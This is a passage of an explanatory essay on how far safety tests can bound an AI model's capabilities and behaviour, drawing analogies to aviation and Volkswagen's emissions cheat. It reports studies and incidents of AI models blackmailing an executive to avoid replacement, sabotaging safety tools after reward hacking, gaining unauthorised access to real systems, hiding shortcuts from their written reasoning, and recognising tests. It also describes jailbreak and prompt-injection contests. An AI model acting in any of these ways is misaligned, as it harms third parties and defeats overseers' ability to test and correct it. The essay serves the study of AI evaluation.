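For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 challenges and gave it a web browser and a terminal for running commands. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of o3, an older OpenAI model. In the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The browser helped little because the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts.

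OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, it did worse than o3, which was also below that level, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests. The team also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests, so the release added little to what attackers could already get. But the team warns that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, none of which stands out.

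This is good evidence about August 2025. If a well-funded team with OpenAI's own methods could not get the model past the threshold, an attacker with less money and expertise very probably couldn't have done so at the time. The evidence is weaker for later years. Many of the model's failures in cybersecurity were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Better harnesses and larger budgets may fix some of these without any change to the model.

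Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated what the model can do. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also estimate that the model could solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live system, but might be feasible for one searching a private copy of open-source code.

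The study therefore does not bound later gains as a load factor bounds loads. Engineers can calculate the limit load before they add a margin to it, but Wallace and colleagues had no estimate of the strongest elicitation to expect, so they could only try hard and report the results they achieved.

### Margins and repeated tests

A developer can also leave room for error by setting the danger threshold low. In the sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues, the buffer for further training is more than 10% of the computing power used in the original training. This is generous, since Davidson and colleagues found that further training typically takes under 1%. It is harder to decide how large the buffer for better prompting and harnesses should be.

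Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete cyberattacks that take a skilled person eight hours. In tests with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model's measured limit is two hours, which appears to leave a fourfold safety margin. By AISI's estimates, the limit rises to 14 hours at 50 million tokens. A larger token budget alone is enough to eliminate the margin, even though it was more than twice the safety factor on an aircraft wing.

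Testers could in principle solve this part of the problem by measuring how scores rise with budget, up to a high budget, then estimating how much an attacker could afford and extrapolating to that amount. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. At the earlier figure of 5.4 points per doubling, an attacker with four times the testers' budget would gain about 11 points. This approach would give a safety margin in the same units as the threat, but the margin would hold only for the harness used in the tests and only while computing prices stay roughly where they are.

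Harnesses and training methods don't have a common unit of this kind. Davidson and colleagues' conversion into training compute comes closest, but different techniques help with different tasks. Two techniques that are each equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute might together be equivalent to a twenty-fivefold increase if their effects multiplied, or little more than fivefold if they fixed the same weakness. A developer who doesn't know which is true can't tell whether a tenfold margin is enough.

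The remaining option is to keep testing after release. Goemans and colleagues want developers to follow public leaderboards and research for new techniques, revise the safety case when something changes, and have a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. Repeated testing can shorten the time a developer relies on a wrong estimate, though it can't establish a limit on later gains. ARC Prize's table dates GPT-5.6's score of 7.78% to 9 July 2026, and OpenAI published its explanation 20 days later.

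A delay of 20 days does no harm in a puzzle game, but if the capability is dangerous, attackers might find the better set-up first. Goemans and colleagues accept that harm could occur faster than monitoring can detect it, and add that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. If somebody found a much better way to use gpt-oss tomorrow, OpenAI could repeat its tests and publish the new result, but it could not withdraw the model, because the weights are open and people can keep and share their copies.

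## Does an AI model behave in use as it did under test?

Even a perfect measure of a model's abilities would not establish how it will behave. A model that can write secure code may still write insecure code, and one that can deceive its users may rarely do so. Developers therefore put a model in staged situations, record its behaviour and expect it to behave in much the same way in use.

Engineers can safely infer how a wing will behave in use from how it behaved under test. The wing bends as far under hydraulic jacks as under a gust of the same force, and engineers can fill in the values between flight-test points because the wing's response changes smoothly. Testers of an AI model have less to rely on, because training may have changed the model's behaviour in situations that nobody tested, and the model may detect that it is being tested and act differently as a result.

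### From insecure code to bad advice

Generalization is how behaviour learned from training examples extends to situations outside them. Developers depend on it because no training set can contain every request. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, learned almost entirely from English examples but could often follow instructions in other languages.

But training can also spread behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. On eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of the trained model's answers were harmful. Some recommended dangerous doses of medicine, and others argued that AI should enslave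 humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Researchers call a model misaligned when its behavior conflicts with what its developers intend, and they call this spread from a narrow task "emergent misalignment". The team had selected the eight questions behind the 20% figure, so it does not predict the rate in ordinary conversations. On a larger set of questions that the team fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect also depends on the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, though it was much weaker in Qwen than in GPT-4o.

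In the control conditions, models trained on secure code behaved normally. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class, so the code alone cannot have caused the harm. The model seems to have learned what the examples implied about an assistant that gives users insecure code without telling them.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. It gave harmful answers to unrelated questions almost only when the marker was present. A tester who did not know about the marker could have asked thousands of questions and passed the model.

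### Why it spreads, and whether anyone can predict it

In 2025, OpenAI researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that helps explain how harmful training makes a model misbehave. The pattern was strongest on text about morally dubious characters, and it became more active after harmful training. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave, while weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct undid most of the damage.

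Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes harmful in general. They could confine the harm to medicine only by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects. General harmfulness fitted the training examples better than harmfulness confined to medicine, and was harder to disrupt with random changes to the model. Roughly speaking, "give harmful answers" is an easier rule to learn than "give harmful answers about medicine only".

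This is a good explanation after the fact, but developers can't yet use it to calculate which training data will cause the problem or how severe it will be. Soligo and colleagues point out that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the original result. When an aircraft maker changes a hydraulic pump, engineers can list the systems connected to it and test those, but nobody has an equivalent list for a change in training data.

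### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than deliberate training on insecure code, which few developers would do. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in training by a trick instead of doing the task. For example, if the score depends on a program passing some checks, the model may write code that makes the checks report success without solving the problem.

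Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied the consequences in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* explains that the experimental model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. The researchers first gave it documents describing some tricks, and it learned to use them. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

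Ordinary safety training then improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but not in tasks where it acted on its own. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

The most effective remedy, similar to the security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This is useful evidence that developers can limit the damage, at least when they suspect which behaviour the training might reward. It is weaker evidence about tricks they have not noticed, because the researchers chose the tricks this experiment began with.

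In a 2025 test, Anthropic had models act as an office email assistant that learned an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic now thinks the behaviour originally came from online text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and claims to have removed the behaviour from newer models.

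Later case studies on Anthropic's research blog describe other failures, such as agents that altered records or hid a code change. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Progress on the blackmail test is real, but a good score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in these other situations, especially after developers have worked on that test specifically.

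### Volkswagen's test detector

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software designed to recognise an emissions test. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published sequence of speeds. The software monitored the car's speed, steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure. When the readings matched the test, in which the wheels turn but nobody steers, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

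In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of several cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US limit by a factor of 15 to 35. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to regulators that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

The laboratory's instruments had worked correctly, and repeating the test would have given the same wrong answer. The same could happen with an AI model that recognises its tests, but the two cases differ. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the detector on purpose, and investigators could later find it in the software. A model's ability to recognise tests comes from general training and may draw on anything in the prompt, and inspectors have no separate piece of code to look for. On the other hand, Volkswagen's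 software always changed the result in the company's favour, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave better, worse or the same.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

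The 96% measures how often a model suspected a test. A model that suspected one in every situation, real or not, would score 100% even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured that ability directly by showing models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Those models are now old, and a similar measurement on current ones would be more useful than another count of how often models suspect a test.

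Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model does not put into words. Investigators examine the model's internal activity, and another model scores how far that activity connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an independent analysis, reports such a connection in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. This measure bears more directly on whether awareness affects behaviour, but it relies on a model's judgement of indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

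Chinese models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a Neo Research finding that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

A little arithmetic shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction p of real cases, that it recognises a fraction r of tests, and that it never misbehaves in a test it recognises. Testers will then see

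observed rate = p × (1 − r)

If r is 0.96, a true rate of 2.5% will look like 0.1% in testing. Normally, 3,000 tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Here only about 120 of those tests are informative, so they support a limit of only 2.5%. If r is 1, no number of tests is enough. These figures describe the worst case. The 96% from AISI should not simply go into the formula, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as usual.

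### Does suspicion change behaviour?

An AI model can behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, in a honeypot, a test environment that offers an easy opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

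That is nearly a fivefold difference. A developer could allow for an error of that size with a margin if the error were stable. But the same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A correction measured on Fable 5.1 would have been nearly useless for its successor. The change between versions matters more than the exact figures, because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment.

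A larger study from OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It looked at long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do, and compared decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use.

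Telling the models what the evaluation was for made a large difference, although telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. The success rate rose when they were told the right purpose and fell when they were told a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would have respected in real use.

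This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured. Nobody has tested that explanation on both sets of tasks. Either way, the two studies show that testers can't correct their results simply by assuming that models always behave better when they know about the test.

Older evidence from the blackmail experiment is suggestive but harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which belief it stated, so whatever made a run seem fake may also have made blackmail less likely.

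### Real people taken for simulations

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity exercises in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A set-up error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

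The false instructions may not fully explain this behaviour. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. It set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's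 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

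They therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because the same excuse appeared when the victims were real. So a model's recognition that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. Good behaviour in an obvious test may disappear in use, but developers can no longer dismiss bad behaviour by saying the model knew nobody would get hurt.

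Newer models behaved better under test, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test. If awareness was the cause, the improvement may not carry over to use, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Less serious cases have occurred on ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

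Anthropic found that all these cases had minimal real-world effects. The cases are good evidence that such behaviour happens outside staged honeypots. We can't calculate a rate from them, because that would also require counting the occasions when Claude could have done something similar and didn't.

### When training changes the evidence

Testers also rely on a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something. This works only while the reasoning remains an accurate record, and training can make it less accurate. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

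The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have concluded that training had removed most of the problem. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The mistake partly resembles one in the Comet's fatigue test, where earlier strength tests had made the specimen tougher than the aircraft in service. De Havilland's engineers could still trust their gauges to read the same after the strength tests as before, whereas Google's training changed both the model and the tool used to measure it.

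A model's written reasoning can also change when nothing penalizes it. 凤凰网 mentions an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored. A short, clean record may therefore mean either that there was nothing to report or that the model wrote down less of its reasoning.

### What carries over, and how to make tests more realistic

Behaviour often carries over to new situations. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also became more aware that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement, but memorised answers can't easily explain a thirtyfold fall across so many unfamiliar situations.

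Newer models also do better on tests of cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The Fable 5.2 experiment found the same on a set of honeypots, which are tasks built as traps. Fable 5.2 had an average cheating rate of about 10%, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited unintended flaws in an ordinary coding benchmark, and it misdescribed its solutions about as often as Opus 5.5 did. The improvement was therefore greatest where the chance to cheat was easiest to recognise as a test.

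Anthropic's search for further incidents gives some reassurance that serious ones are not widespread. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. It could still have missed some, as an earlier search did, and most of the transcripts came from training and testing rather than from customers.

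Developers have several ways to make a test harder to recognise, and the most basic is to make its environment more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. Making a test realistic enough becomes harder as models get better at noticing small errors.

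Another method is to change the model's internal activity during the test. In 2025, Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to write Python code in one style under test and another in use. They compared its internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that described real use, then shifted the activity towards the second. The model switched to its real-use style even when the prompt contained clues that it was in a test. The researchers could check that the method worked because they had planted the difference themselves. With a commercial model, nobody knows in advance whether or how its behaviour in use differs from its behaviour under test, and the shift might change more than whether the model treats the prompt as a test.

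In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside testers should start earlier, because some recent incidents arose long before the model was finished and tests on the finished model could not have caught them. It wants evaluators to have the same access as a company's own employees, so that they could see how a behaviour developed during training and whether a model scored low on misbehaviour because it behaved better or because it got better at recognising the test.

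Taking the test material from real use is the closest equivalent to driving the Volkswagen on the road. OpenAI has done this since at least 2025, by removing personal details from past conversations and having a new model write the next reply. Most of the conversation is real, so it looks real. OpenAI has also begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. If the gap stayed about the same from one model to the next, testers could correct for it much as engineers correct wind-tunnel results. Six models are too few to show that it will.

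Replayed conversations are much better evidence about common faults than about rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a model does something less than once in a million conversations, OpenAI would have to replay about three million and find no case of it. An agent's actions are harder to replay, because the websites, files and people it dealt with have to respond to whatever the new model does. Letting the new model act on the real ones can do harm, as it did in AISI's test. Testers can simulate them instead, but the simulation again gives the model signs that it is being tested.

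## What is a failure rate worth when an attacker chooses the input?

Even if a model got through three million replayed conversations without a failure, the resulting limit of one in a million on its failure rate would hold only for ordinary conversations like those. An attacker's conversations differ because the attacker writes them to make the safeguards fail.

A failure rate is an average over inputs:

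failure rate = Σ D(x) × p(x)

Here D(x) is the share of all requests that are request x, and p(x) is the chance that the safeguards fail on it. A test estimates this sum, the average failure rate, for one D. An attacker can't change p but can choose a different D, and does best by sending only the request with the highest p. If that request is rare in ordinary use, the measured average puts almost no limit on how high its p can be.

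### One in a million

Take a safeguard that fails on one random request in a million. Someone who makes a million independent tries has this chance of at least one failure:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can get different answers. If a safeguard has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any request, an attacker who gets one harmful answer needs about a million more tries to get another. If another safeguard always fails on one request in a million and never on the others, an attacker who finds that request can use it again, and so can anyone who reads it on a forum. Both safeguards have the same average failure rate, and a test that sends each request once can't distinguish them.

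If the service handles 100 million requests a day, it has about 100 random failures a day. If 1,000 people each send the shared request ten times in one day, they add 10,000 failures, and the service's failure rate rises about a hundredfold even though nobody has changed the safeguard.

Something similar happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that a publicly available attack on the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, from biological weapons to cyberattacks.

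### Two public contests

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. Prompt injection is mainly a problem for agents, because they read a lot of other people's text and can act on it.

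*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in spring 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. Of about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 succeeded, or 3.4%. Every model failed at least once on every kind of misbehaviour targeted. When the organisers replayed some of the best attacks, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours on the first try, and most models failed on nearly all of them within 10 to 100 tries. The 3.4% includes the attempts people made while still working out what would succeed, so it greatly understates the chances of an attacker who starts with attacks already known to work.

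*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action without giving its user any sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

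Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of 0.5%, but it failed on 13 of the 37 behaviours. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, that raised the failure rate at least a hundredfold with no change to the model. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Competing products evidently share weaknesses, so an agent from one company is a poor backup for an agent from another. One contestant wrote the most widely successful attack, which needed only small changes to work in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

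Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading these rates as measures of real-world security. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn to trigger it. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

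Fixed lists of old attacks are a poor test for the same reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them over 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero.

### The trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most heavily tested safeguards. These separate models screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and they stop an answer when it looks dangerous. Their main purpose is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful requests in a field. A single harmful answer is less of a worry, because an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row.

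*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large trial. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody succeeded.

Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, in which people tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

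The two results are compatible. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, they will find none in about 28% of 4,720-hour trials. The first trial was therefore weak evidence that the system was any stronger than the one that people broke in public. A constant rate is also a doubtful assumption, since one person may find as much in an hour as another does in a hundred.

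The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the system. It counted an attack as a serious breach if the attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

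| Version | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which screens requests and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Screens each answer together with its request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap screen first, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The production version looks almost four times as strong as the earlier design, but one breach is very little evidence. If the production version were no stronger, testers would have expected 3.7 breaches and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The count alone doesn't establish that the improvement is real, but it probably is, partly because the production version fixes known weaknesses.

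The denominator in the last column is the number of attempts by people who were still searching, and the rate depends on who they were, so it is not a failure rate in the sense that aviation uses. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The relevant number of hours also depends on whether the question is how soon a crowd will find a breach or what one capable person can do alone. Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production version, but the person who found the one serious breach needed only 30.

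### A forecast of the worst request

Engineers use gust records to extend a curve from moderately rare events to rarer ones, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing the same for AI models.

The first step is to estimate p, the chance of a harmful output, separately for each test request. This gives much more information than counting failures. If the model refuses a request a hundred times in a row, the failure count is zero, but p may still be one in 10,000.

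They then look only at the requests with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the level that just one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the p of the worst request to expect among n. To extend Q to larger n, they convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, offers three possible shapes for the top end of such a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the share S of requests that score above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is high:

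ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one request in n exceeds is the one where S = 1/n, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

If p is written as 10 to a negative power, every tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 to 1,000 requests reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The forecast exponent is then 2.67 for 10,000 requests, or about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 requests, or about 1 in 60. The developer should therefore expect one request among 100,000 to work about once in 60 tries, even though no request in the test worked more than about once in 10,000.

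To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests as the test and forecast the value for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the wider set of trials, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

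A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 250 on average and were too low 72% of the time, so typical requests are evidently a poor guide to the worst ones.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds if a user sends each of them once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one request works can be high even if no single request works often. Forecasts of this chance for up to 500,000 requests, based on 1,000 test requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

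Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that directly. But a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5.

The method is therefore promising for forecasts up to about a thousand times beyond the test. A popular service handles billions of requests, so a developer who tests 1,000 would have to extend the curve by a factor of a million or more. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they could not check it against experience, as engineers do with the design gust.

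### What an adaptive attacker changes

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers do not adapt, and that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests. Their experiments guaranteed this by having the same model write both sets from the same instructions. An attacker who thinks of a new kind of request draws from a different distribution, and the ten highest scores in the test contain no information about it.

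Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest that may show this. For several models, successes began to climb faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a method that worked and were reusing it. A curve fitted to the first few thousand attempts would not have predicted the change.

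The forecast for a set of requests also assumes that each is sent once. In the invented example, the worst of 100,000 requests works once in 60 tries on average, and an attacker who has found it will send it repeatedly.

The forecast is still useful when attackers adapt, because they can always fall back on the unadapted requests. If the forecast risk from those requests is already unacceptable, the developer has good reason not to release the model. A low forecast is much less informative, except about accidental failures in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues also tested one such case, where a model with various business instructions had to choose between an acceptable action and, for example, one that increased its own power. Nobody in that experiment was trying to make the model misbehave, and the forecasts worked reasonably well.

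### Counting the attacker's effort

Developers and testers increasingly report how many hours or dollars it takes to defeat a safeguard. Aviation regulators assess electronic attacks in a similar way, but they grade the difficulty instead of measuring it in hours or dollars.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. This increase of about 40 times is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. But the first model took only 10 minutes because a working method was already public, whereas the second required a new one. If somebody published the new method, jailbreaking the second model could take minutes too.

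The time a jailbreak takes also depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026, Davies's team at AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026). So a developer can't quote the figure for its best-defended subject as if it applied to the whole model. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break either. UK AISI found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to attack, and thinks resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

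For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. Here, that means a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

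These figures allow a fair comparison because all four models faced the same attacks. They also support the limited claim that somebody with $300 and this toolkit will probably fail against Fable 5, but they don't show that an expert would fail. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and says that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. An attacker who can choose between the four models will also choose the cheapest to jailbreak, so the $14,000 cost protects the public only if the weaker models can't be used to do the same harm.

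Attackers also pay to find a jailbreak only once. If 1,000 people share one that cost $14,000 to find, the cost is $14 each.

Automation is making expert hours an unstable measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI used to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and considers too effective to release. Developers can use such tools to find weaknesses before attackers do, but an estimate in expert hours goes out of date once an attacker no longer needs an expert.

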